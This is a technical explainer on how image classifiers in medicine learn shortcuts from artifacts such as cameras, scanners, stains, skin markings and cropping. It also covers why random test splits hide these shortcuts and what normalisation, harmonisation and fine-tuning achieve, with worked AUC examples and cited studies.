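# Hidden artifacts in medical imaging data and how to find them before deployment

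## How a model comes to use signals that are not about the disease

Medical image classifiers are programs that take a picture of a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and return a number indicating how likely a disease is. Most are neural networks, which developers train on many images with known diagnoses instead of writing rules about tumours or fluid on the lung. Training finds whatever combination of pixels separates the diseased cases from the healthy ones, and parts of that combination may have nothing to do with disease. Hospitals differ in their cameras, patients and habits, and these differences leave traces in the images. A network that uses these traces can score well in the laboratory and then fail in a clinic where they no longer correlate with the diagnosis.

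### Training and scoring a classifier

Training starts with a set of images, each with a label such as "malignant" or "benign" that usually comes from a biopsy or a specialist's reading. The network computes an output between 0 and 1 for each image. A formula called the loss turns the gap between output and label into a penalty, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, in small steps that lower the average penalty. The loss does not measure why the network gave an answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a network that has to tell land birds from water birds and receives pictures and labels, but no information on what makes a bird one or the other.

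Developers keep some of the labelled images, usually a random share, out of training and score the finished network on them. This held-out test set guards against overfitting, where a network has in effect memorised its training images and does badly on others.

To score a classifier, one can pick a cutoff and count every output above it as positive. The true positive rate is the share of diseased cases above the cutoff, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy cases above it. Lowering the cutoff raises both. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes this trade-off over all cutoffs. The University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* explains that the AUC also equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher output than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.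 Only the order of the outputs matters, so a model that gives every diseased case 0.51 and every healthy case 0.49 has a perfect AUC. The AUC does not show which part of the image produced that order.

### Artifact, shortcut and confounder

An artifact is anything in a medical image that comes from how, where or by whom the image was made, and not from the patient's disease. Examples include a camera's colour balance, a ruler beside a mole and a technician's way of cropping. Radiologists often use the word only for visible faults such as motion blur, but a sharp image can also contain many artifacts in this wider sense.

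A shortcut is a signal that a trained model relies on because it was correlated with the label in the training data, though it is not evidence of the disease. An artifact is part of the image, and whether it becomes a shortcut depends on the model, so the same ruler may affect one network and not another. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test images like the training images but fail on images that differ from them systematically. The classic comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*). A shortcut can also be a fact about the patient rather than an artifact. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in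 Medical Imaging*, studied networks that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the misleading signal.

A confounder is a common cause of the label and some other signal, which makes the two correlated even though neither causes the other. If a hospital sends its most worrying cases to a specialist clinic with its own camera, the referral determines both which camera takes the picture and how likely the picture is to show cancer. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading signal itself. The 2024 survey advises against this, and the causal meaning is more useful because it identifies the source of the correlation.

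Most artifacts are harmless. An artifact becomes dangerous when it is correlated with the label and a network can detect it in the image. *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for screening medical image datasets, calls these conditions utility and detectability, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) ranks a dataset's attributes on both. Both conditions are necessary. If two hospitals use different scanners but see the same share of sick patients, knowing the scanner doesn't help predict the diagnosis. If the shares differ but the scanners produce indistinguishable images, a network can't tell which scanner was used. People are poor judges of detectability, since Geirhos and colleagues point to shortcut features in fine, high-frequency patterns that people can barely see. Any difference between a source with many sick patients and a source with few can meet both conditions, so nobody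 can list every dangerous artifact in advance.

### Two clinics and two cameras

Suppose clinic A, a referral centre, supplies 1,000 skin images from one camera, and 40% of them are malignant. Clinic B, which screens the general public, supplies 1,000 images from another camera, and 5% are malignant. A model that learns to recognise only the camera can do no better than output each clinic's malignancy rate.

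| Source | Malignant | Benign | Output of the camera-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, first camera | 400 | 600 | 0.40 |
| Clinic B, second camera | 50 | 950 | 0.05 |
| Both together | 450 | 1,550 | |

With a cutoff anywhere between 0.05 and 0.40, the model flags every image from clinic A. It catches 400 of the 450 malignant cases, a true positive rate of 89%, and wrongly flags 600 of the 1,550 benign ones, a false positive rate of 39%.

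The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen malignant image above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. In 54.5% of such pairs, the malignant image comes from clinic A and the benign one from clinic B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 4.3%, the clinics are reversed and the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 41.2%, both images come from the same camera and the outputs tie. The AUC is therefore 0.545 + 0.206, or about 0.75. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that the AUC of any model with only two possible outputs is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate, which gives a quicker calculation here of ½ × (400/450 + 950/1,550). Muschelli also warns that the result depends on how ties are treated. Giving them no credit would yield 0.54 here, but most common statistical software counts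 them as half.

The model has no ability to recognise skin cancer, though a reader who saw only the AUC of 0.75 would think it had some. At a third clinic with a single camera, every image gets the same output, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5. The model flags every patient there if the camera resembles clinic A's, and nobody if it resembles clinic B's. The AUC would drop to 0.25 if the two cameras in the example swapped malignancy rates. Müller and Berens illustrate shortcut learning with this kind of reversal, in which an association changes direction between training and use.

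Real networks seldom use the camera alone, and a network that uses both the camera and the lesion is harder to notice. Suppose another model uses only the lesion and has an AUC of 0.80 within either clinic. If it also uses the camera, optimally weighted, its AUC on the pooled images rises to about 0.88 (assuming normally distributed lesion scores with equal spread in both groups). At the third clinic, its AUC is back to 0.80. A developer who chooses the version with the higher AUC on pooled images will choose the one that uses the camera.

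### Why training favours the easier signal

In the example, the network can lower its loss by identifying the camera before it has learned anything about skin. A network that ignores the image does best by giving every patient the overall malignancy rate, 0.225, which yields an average loss of 0.53 under cross-entropy, the usual penalty. Telling the cameras apart lowers the loss to 0.44. That may require only the average colour of the picture, whereas telling a melanoma from a harmless mole requires borders, texture and structure. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace the problem to averaging the loss. Because the average loss does not account for the misleading attribute, training prioritises that attribute when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the signs of disease.

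Few of the images could correct the model. Clinic B's 50 malignant cases, where relying on the camera would give the wrong diagnosis, make up 2.5% of the data. A large network can memorise such exceptions, as the 2024 survey notes, and reach a low training loss without learning a usable rule for classifying lesions.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a signal's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. The researchers built artificial datasets with two signals. The core signal gave the right label 90% of the time, and the other was less reliable but amplified, so that it took up more of the input. With enough amplification, the networks relied on the less reliable signal much more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and the effect was stronger in deeper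 networks. The same effect appeared in simple pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape partly predicted the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less reliable. The experiments did not include skin images, but the finding bears directly on them because a camera's colour cast covers the entire picture, while a lesion often covers only a small part.

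Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) give a mathematical account of the speed in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They split a network's output into independent components, each with an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast training fits it. After training time t, the error in a component is e^(−ηλt) times its initial value, where η is the step size. If one component has ten times the eigenvalue of another, 63% of the error in the slower one remains when the error in the faster one is down to 1%. If most images in a dataset cluster by a misleading attribute, the components that follow those clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so training fits them first. These components also keep more influence on the output after training, even under a remedy that limits the network's most confident outputs.

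The two accounts differ on which networks develop the preference. Hermann and colleagues prove that extra availability creates no bias in linear networks, the simplest kind, but does once a layer is nonlinear. Lim and colleagues find a preference in linear networks too when the images within each cluster vary a lot, whereas the earlier proof assumes they vary little. The disagreement matters less for medical imaging, because both accounts predict a bias in the deep, nonlinear networks used there. Both rely on simplified mathematics and on experiments with artificial data and everyday photographs.

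Other experiments suggest that longer training would not cure the problem. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks learned the core signal more slowly when the misleading signal was simpler or stronger, and they did not forget the misleading signal even after fully learning the core one. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) followed a network as it trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays and found signs of harmful signals after just the first pass through the data.

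### Why a random test split hides the problem

A random test set of 400 of the 2,000 skin images will include about 200 from each clinic, with about 80 malignant cases from clinic A and 10 from clinic B. On this set, the camera-only model catches 80 of 90 malignant cases and wrongly flags 120 of 310 benign ones. These rates and the AUC of 0.75 are the same as before because random sampling preserves the link between camera and diagnosis. A larger test set would only estimate the AUC more precisely, and averaging over many random splits would give the same result. A random split does reveal overfitting, since memorising training images doesn't help with new ones, but a shortcut works as well on the held-out images as on the training images.

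Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing with a toy task. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three also work on new pictures of the same kind, so a test on those pictures does not show which rule the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were placed elsewhere. Adding more data of the same kind does not solve the problem, because large datasets also have systematic biases. *Beyond Distribution Shift* found that plots of accuracy and AUC during training were not enough to reveal the misleading signals in its networks either.

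A test can tell the rules apart only if it breaks the link between the signal and the label or holds the signal constant. External validation means testing a model on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, consider it necessary for a proper assessment of performance in the clinic. Stratified evaluation means measuring performance separately within groups that share an attribute, such as all patients photographed with the same camera. Either would expose the camera-only model, which has an AUC of 0.5 at the third clinic and at each of the first two when they are scored separately. Scoring the first two separately requires no new images. But the model could still reach an AUC of 0.75 at a new hospital that used the first camera for referrals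 and the second for screening, and scoring by camera is possible only if someone has recorded which camera took each picture and thinks to check.

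## Colour, scanner and site differences

The camera-only model in the two-clinic example works only if the two cameras produce distinguishable pictures, as different cameras nearly always do. An image passes through several steps between the patient and the stored file, and each step leaves traces that depend on the equipment, its settings or a laboratory's routine.

### Light and colour in photographs

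A digital camera measures red, green and blue light, and these values depend on the lamp as well as the skin. White balance corrects for the lamp by multiplying the three colours by separate factors so that a white surface comes out white. In automatic mode the camera estimates these factors from the picture, so a large red lesion can change the colour of the healthy skin around it. The manufacturer's software then adjusts contrast, saturation and sharpness. Dermatoscopes, the magnifying instruments doctors use to examine moles, also differ in their light. Some use polarised light, which suppresses reflections from the skin surface and reveals deeper structures. In photographs of the retina, the flash has to enter through the pupil, so pupil size and camera alignment affect how bright and even the picture is.

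Calibration removes some of the colour differences between devices. A clinic photographs a chart of known colours, computes the correction that turns the measured colours into the known ones, and applies it to later pictures. In pathology, a glass slide with known colours serves the same purpose. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (2023) evaluated one such slide on four scanner models from two vendors, using software that grades prostate cancer. A calibration is valid only until the device drifts, and in that study some time passed between scanning the calibration slide and scanning the patients' slides. Colour calibration also doesn't correct differences in sharpness or noise.

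### Stain and slide scanner in pathology

A pathology laboratory first freezes tissue or fixes it in formalin, and each method leaves its own artifacts. Thin slices of tissue are almost colourless, so the laboratory stains them, usually with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, note that the colour depends on the formulation of the stains and on how long the laboratory applies them. A slide scanner then makes a very large digital image of the stained slide.

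Scanners alone make a visible difference. *SCORPION* (2025), a dataset of the same tissue on several scanners, includes images of identical structures that differ in colour, contrast and texture. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 slides on five devices to separate the scanner's effect from biology. Such effects do not always show up in the AUC. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* (2026), in a controlled comparison of identical slides, the scanner changed the calibration of models (whether an output of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% risk) even where the AUC stayed nearly the same. For example, a scanner that raises every output by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged but pushes some patients over the cutoff for treatment.

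### Field strength, sequence and reconstruction in MRI and CT

An MRI scanner places the patient in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and records the signal that comes back. The field strength, measured in tesla (T), affects how far the signal stands out from the noise. The timing of pulses and measurements, called the sequence, determines which tissues look bright. Reconstruction, the computation that turns the signal into a picture, uses filters that affect sharpness and the texture of the noise. MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so the same tissue can have different values on two scanners. CT values have a fixed scale, but CT reconstruction also requires choosing a filter, and a sharper filter gives crisper edges and grainier noise.

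In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) tested which differences a network will use. They took MRI scans of more than 900 patients with invasive breast cancer from one university hospital and trained networks to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one. The records covered over 100 features of patients, devices and protocols. To test a feature, the researchers built training and validation sets in which all tumour slices came from patients with one value, such as a 1.5T scanner, and all tumour-free slices from patients with another, such as a 3T scanner. The test set had no such link between the feature and tumours. Many features were too unbalanced or incomplete to split the patients this way, and the paper reports results for five.

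| Feature tied to the label | Validation accuracy (ResNet-50 / ViT-B) | Test accuracy (ResNet-50 / ViT-B) |
|---|---|---|
| None, 150 training patients | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| Menopausal status | 0.85 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| Field strength | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.52 / 0.55 |
| Vertical orientation | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.52 |

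Field strength and orientation dominated the networks' predictions. When field strength was tied to the label, the networks labelled every 1.5T image as a tumour and every 3T image as tumour-free, although a person can't tell 1.5T and 3T images apart by eye. When orientation was tied to the label instead, they classified every image by whether it faced up or down. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same result, and validation accuracy reached about 100% within the first few passes through the data.

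The experiment measures how readily a network uses a feature that perfectly predicts the label, which is rare in a real dataset. It does not measure how often field strength misleads models in practice. The researchers created the orientation signal by flipping images during preparation. A 3T scanner is also a different machine from a 1.5T one, so the networks may have used some property other than field strength. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in less artificial settings, where diagnostic models exploited the manufacturer of an MRI scanner and the hospital that took a chest X-ray.

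### Fingerprints of single devices

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested whether collecting all images on one model of scanner avoids the problem, using four devices of a single commercial model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses of several wavelengths into the body, where tissue absorbs the light and emits ultrasound, which an array of sensors detects. It can map blood oxygen, for example.

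In a water tank, three of the devices differed in sensor noise, in laser energy at each wavelength and in the signal from the membrane at the tip of the probe. Patient images from two devices also differed in other ways. Device 1 had four broken sensors out of 256 and a ring-shaped noise pattern, while on device 2 every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The researchers corrected for these faults, filtered the noise and aligned the depth of the skin. The statistical dependence between image content and device then fell from 0.440 to 0.189, where 0 means no dependence. The dependence between image content and disease barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.043, so even the corrected images depended about four times as strongly on the device as on the disease.

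A network could still tell the two devices apart perfectly after correction, with an AUC of 1.0. On patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, its AUC was 0.98 with all the wavelengths and 0.74 with only one. The traces are spread across the image, so no single visible fault can explain these results.

The researchers then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the leg arteries, in data from 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients. They varied the association between device and disease, measured by the phi coefficient. Phi is 0 when both devices have the same share of sick people and 1 or −1 when one device has only sick people and the other only healthy ones. Bias was already evident at a phi of 0.25. If half of all subjects are sick and each device supplies half of the images, this corresponds to 62.5% sick on one device and 37.5% on the other. The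 two skin clinics in the earlier example have a phi of 0.42. When device and disease were perfectly associated, the networks relied on the device alone.

The difficulty of the task contributed to this result. Without help from the device, the AUC for the disease was only about 0.77, so the device was by far the easier signal to learn. Bender and colleagues expect a weaker effect where the disease is easier to see or the devices are more alike. The two devices in the disease experiment were different versions of the same model, one with European CE certification and one without, which may explain part of the effect. The experiment has not yet been repeated with two devices of the same version. But a single device can cause the same problem if a study recruits its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, and the device's sensors degrade or its software changes during recruitment.

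When the researchers balanced the training data so that phi was 0, the disease networks performed about equally well on both devices, even though their early layers still held information about the device. Balancing meant discarding images, which can make predictions noisier in a small dataset.

### Compression and resizing

Storing the image adds more traces. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones. Stronger compression rounds off more detail and can leave faint edges between blocks. Resizing has a similar effect, because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels and so reduces noise. Two pictures shrunk to the same size can therefore still differ in graininess if one was originally much larger. Image size can itself identify the clinic,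 which a dataset audit can check. Howard and colleagues cite research in which JPEG quality strongly confounded classification of pathology slides. They sampled their own slides at a fixed scale to limit such effects, but did not test whether a network could detect the compression.

### Site signatures in pathology slides

Together, these traces form a site signature that lets a model identify which hospital an image came from. Howard and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 using tumour slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive to which many hospitals contributed. They trained a network to identify the contributing hospital within each of six cancer types and obtained average AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998. A network given only clinical data, such as age and tumour stage, averaged just 0.623, so most of the signature came from how the slides were made rather than from differences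 between the hospitals' patients.

A network can pick up this information without training on hospital names. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) used features from two existing networks, meaning the lists of numbers they convert images into, to identify which of more than 140 contributing sites an image came from. Accuracy was 70% with a network trained only on non-medical pictures and more than 86% with one trained to recognise cancer types in TCGA. The second figure should be read with some caution because, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* points out, each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so recognising the cancer already narrows down the site.

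Since then, pathology has moved to foundation models, large networks that learn general features from huge numbers of slides. Developers then train small classifiers on those features for particular tasks. Despite the extra data, the features of some of these models still reveal which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten models on 2,000 small image patches from five contributing sites and five cancer types. A simple classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the site with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. For another, UNI2-h, the figures were 96% and 75%.

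They also introduced a robustness index, which compares each patch with the 50 patches whose features are most similar. The index divides the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital, with both counts summed over all patches. A value below 1 means that similarity depends more on hospital than on cancer type. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and only Virchow2, at 1.2, exceeded 1. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2 named the wrong cancer, more than 95% of the closest patches that led to the error came from the same hospital as the misclassified patch, compared with 20% expected by chance.

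A larger benchmark, PathoROB, came out later in 2025 and was published in a journal in June 2026. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD developed it with the company Aignostics and others, using about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD reports that the hospital could be identified from the features of 20 foundation models with 88–98% accuracy, and that every model had robustness deficits. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. Aignostics has a commercial interest in the results because it uses the benchmark to promote its own model, but the data and code are public and the findings agree with the earlier ones.

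PathoROB uses a revised index that counts only two kinds of neighbour: patches of the same class from another hospital, and patches of another class from the same hospital. The index is the share of the first kind, from 0 to 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports values from 0.463 to 0.877 across the 20 models. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) objects that a patch with neither kind of neighbour silently drops out of the score, so two models may be compared on different subsets of the data. This objection weakens the exact ranking of models more than the general finding, which has independent support from tests that predict the hospital directly.

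Researchers disagree about whether scale improves robustness. BIFOLD reports that larger models with more diverse training data did best, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) concludes from the literature that features represent hospital and scanner more prominently than biology, regardless of scale. These views are partly compatible, since even the best models in PathoROB were not fully robust.

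### From detectable to harmful

Information about the hospital does harm only if a classifier uses it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* on six foundation models and four two-class tasks, such as telling benign from malignant skin tumours. They drew training sets from two hospitals and increased the association between hospital and diagnosis in five steps, from none to complete. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which equals the absolute value of phi in a two-by-two table. The test slides had no such association, and accuracy on them fell as the association in training grew.

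The decline varied widely between models. Averaged over all strengths, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for the two diagnoses, where guessing gives 50%) on two subtypes of breast cancer was 88.8% for the model CONCH and 61.7% for KAIKO. CONCH and KEEP, both trained on text as well as images, encoded the least information about the hospital, and KAIKO encoded the most. But on lymph node slides KEEP averaged 54.8%, below KAIKO's 61.6%. The averages reflect general ability at the task as well as robustness, so KEEP may just be poor at classifying lymph node slides, but a good robustness index evidently doesn't guarantee good results.

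Evidence from soft tissue tumours is more favourable. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared seven AI models under controlled changes of stain and scanner and found several encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This is compatible with the other results, because the hospital can be detectable in a model's features without being useful for the diagnosis.

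### What stain normalisation removes

Stain normalisation recolours every slide to resemble a reference slide. The method of Reinhard and colleagues first converts the image to a colour space with one channel for brightness and two for colour. In each channel it then replaces every pixel value x with

x′ = (x − m) × s_ref / s + m_ref,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the slide, and m_ref and s_ref those of the reference. Finally it converts the image back. The recoloured slide has the reference's average colour and spread. This can go too far: a slide full of tumour cells is more purple than a slide of fatty tissue for biological reasons, and the method makes their averages equal anyway.

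Macenko's method models the stains themselves:

1. It converts each pixel's brightness into optical density, the negative logarithm of the share of light that passes through. Density is proportional to the amount of stain, and the densities of two stains add up. The method discards nearly transparent pixels.
2. Each remaining pixel is now a point with three coordinates, for red, green and blue. With two stains the points lie close to a plane, which the method finds from the directions in which they vary most.
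3. The points at the two edges of the fan that they form in this plane give the colours of pure hematoxylin and pure eosin on that slide.
4. The method calculates how much of each stain every pixel contains, rescales the amounts to match the reference, and redraws the image with the reference's two stain colours.

Both methods apply one colour rule to the whole image, so they do not undo differences in blur, noise, resolution or compression, which affect how a pixel relates to its neighbours. Howard and colleagues found that normalisation reduced some differences in average colour between hospitals but had little effect on measures of texture. The network could still identify the hospital, with an average AUC above 0.850 for every cancer type and every method. Converting the slides to forms of grayscale reduced the AUC most, but probably also removed some biological information.

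Even stain differences partly survive normalisation. In a further experiment, Howard and colleagues took 69 slides from a single hospital and added an artificial staining artifact to 23 of them. A network identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00 before normalisation and at least 0.934 after it, whichever method was used. They still recommend normalisation because other studies report better accuracy on outside data with it, perhaps because a weaker stain signal makes the network more likely to learn the biology.

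### Harmonising the features

Statistical harmonisation leaves the image alone and corrects the features that a model extracts from it. ComBat, the best-known method, dates from 2007, when statisticians developed it for gene-expression measurements from different laboratory batches. It assumes that each feature y of a patient at a given hospital has the form

y = α + βx + γ + δε.

Here α is the feature's overall mean, βx is the effect of known facts x about the patient (such as the diagnosis), γ is the hospital's shift, δ is its spread, and ε is the patient's own deviation. ComBat estimates α and β from all hospitals together, and then γ and δ for each hospital. It pulls each hospital's estimates towards that hospital's average over all features, so that a hospital with few patients does not get extreme corrections. Then it subtracts α, βx and γ from each value, divides the remainder by δ,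 and adds α and βx back.

This works only if the method can separate the hospital's shift from the effect of disease. Suppose a feature is 1 for every malignant mole and 0 for every benign one, and the camera doesn't affect it. Its mean is 0.40 at clinic A and 0.05 at clinic B because clinic A sees more cancer. If a correction subtracts these means without regard to diagnosis, a malignant mole gets 0.60 at clinic A and 0.95 at clinic B, so the correction creates a difference between the clinics. Entering the diagnosis as x prevents this in the training data, but a new patient has no diagnosis yet. If each hospital contributes only one diagnosis, no calculation can separate the two effects. The trade-journal article *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* describes technical variation as difficult to tell from biological variation and rarely feasible to remove completely.

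ComBat has had mixed results in pathology. Carretero and colleagues tested it on 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset, and found that it lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 and raised it in 14. The average change was −0.63 percentage points, with results ranging from a loss of 8.5 points on breast cancer subtypes to a gain of 7.8 on lymph node slides. BIFOLD is more positive about correcting features after training and reports that several techniques substantially reduced errors driven by hospital differences, though none eliminated them.

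Subtracting each hospital's mean from image features can still leave the hospital identifiable. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) applied this correction to the features of stomach tissue slides. The hospitals' clusters disappeared in a two-dimensional plot, but a classifier that used each slide's 15 nearest neighbours still identified the hospital with 70.9% accuracy, down from 91.0% before the correction. Always guessing the largest hospital would give 52%. Whitening, which also equalises the spread of the features and removes the correlations between them, lowered accuracy to 57–59% but did not improve the diagnosis. A plot without visible clusters is therefore weak evidence that the site signature is gone.

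### Teaching a model to ignore stain and scanner

The newest approach changes the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* used slices of the same tissue samples in all 91 combinations of 13 stains and seven scanners. In training, the model had to match patches of the same spot across two combinations and distinguish them from patches of other spots. All the candidates for a match came from one combination, so recognising the stain or scanner did not help. The PathoROB index rose for all seven models, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The models also got better at matching spots across stains and scanners left out of training. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar average gain over ten models, from 0.72 to 0.87.

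These gains are larger than those from recolouring, but the first study used the PathoROB index to choose which version of each model to keep, which biases its result on that benchmark upward. Correcting for a scanner from a single scan is harder. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) used other regions of the same slide to estimate the scanner's effect, and reduced the distance between features of the same tissue on different scanners by 16–39%, so most of it remained. A model trained on matched slides can learn to ignore only the differences between those slides. The 91 slides came from one set of tissue samples, so the training did not cover differences between hospitals in surgery, fixation or patients.

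## Framing, markings and operators' habits

Recolouring slides and harmonising features can reduce the traces of equipment, but they don't remove the effects of choices made by the people who take the images. A technician positions the patient, a doctor decides which mole to photograph and whether to lay a ruler beside it, and a sonographer decides when to freeze the screen. Each acts partly on a suspicion about the diagnosis. Because the suspicion is often right, the traces it leaves in the image correlate with the disease, even when all the images come from one machine in one hospital.

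### Position, crop and border

A patient who can stand usually has a chest X-ray with the chest against the detector, so the beam enters through the back. If the patient is too ill to stand, the technician slides the detector behind the back and the beam enters from the front. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in the second arrangement it is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. A network can easily detect this difference, and since sicker patients more often have the front-to-back image, the beam's direction also helps predict many diagnoses. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which networks learned the patient's position as a shortcut for COVID-19.

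A disease can itself cause artifacts in an image. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, mention MRI scans blurred by movement, because Parkinson's disease causes a tremor or because a patient with dementia has trouble following instructions to lie still. A network could learn to identify the disease from the blur rather than from the brain itself.

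Crop and zoom also follow habits. People who photograph a mole centre it, and those who prepare datasets often crop around it again. Lin and colleagues showed how this can mislead a segmentation network, which marks the pixels that belong to a lesion or organ. The networks they studied compute each value from a small neighbourhood of pixels. At the edge of the picture, part of that neighbourhood is missing, and most such networks fill the gap with zeros, which gives pixels near the edge a recognisable pattern. If lesions hardly ever touch the edge in the training data, the network learns to associate this pattern with healthy skin.

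To test this, the researchers trained two networks of the same design on a public collection of skin images, one on the original pictures and the other on randomly chosen quarters of them, in which the lesion often ran up to the edge. On quartered pictures, the first network performed worse the farther a region lay from the centre, and it labelled almost no edge pixels as lesion. The second performed about equally well everywhere. The centred lesions caused this problem only in combination with the zeros, a technical choice unrelated to skin. Random cropping in training is an easy remedy, but according to a review that Lin and colleagues cite, fewer than 15% of papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 used it.

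Black borders appear when a technician narrows the X-ray beam to the body part being examined, when the round lens of a dermatoscope leaves dark corners, or when software pads a narrow picture to make it square. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train networks not to use the border and background of chest X-rays. The method maps which regions contribute to the network's output and adds a penalty when more of that contribution comes from outside the lungs than inside. A second penalty discourages dependence on brightness, texture or shape alone. With both penalties, the F1-score of a standard network (a combined measure of how many cases it finds and how many of its alarms are right) rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

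That gain is weak evidence that the network stopped using the border. The training and test images came from the same pool, so the border is as informative in testing as in training. The team also enlarged the smaller classes with altered copies before splitting the data, so versions of one picture may have ended up in both sets. And the penalty is zero as long as the lungs receive at least half of the heat, so the network could still rely a good deal on the rest of the picture.

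### Ink, rulers and stickers on the skin

Surgeons often outline a mole in violet ink before cutting it out. Doctors also tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the picture is a sign of concern. Kelly and colleagues describe a classifier that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and co-workers tested how ink affects a network's diagnoses. The network was approved in Europe as a medical device and had been trained on more than 120,000 dermatoscope images. In 2018 they photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the pictures by hand to remove the ink. Because they tested the network on all three versions of each lesion, differences between patients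 can't explain the results. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the network correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of benign moles that it correctly classifies as benign. The false alarm counts below are calculated from the specificities.

| Version of the image | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
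| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms, while the AUC fell by only 0.047. The markings raised the model's outputs overall, which pushed many benign moles over the cutoff but changed the ranking much less. With only 23 melanomas, the experiment could not show whether ink affects sensitivity. The researchers suggest, as a possible cause, that ink was more common beside melanomas in the training images.

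In this experiment on markings, the cropped pictures produced 14 fewer false alarms than even the pictures without ink. Ink can't account for that difference, so the change in framing must have affected the outputs, perhaps because cropping enlarged the lesion or removed the surrounding skin.

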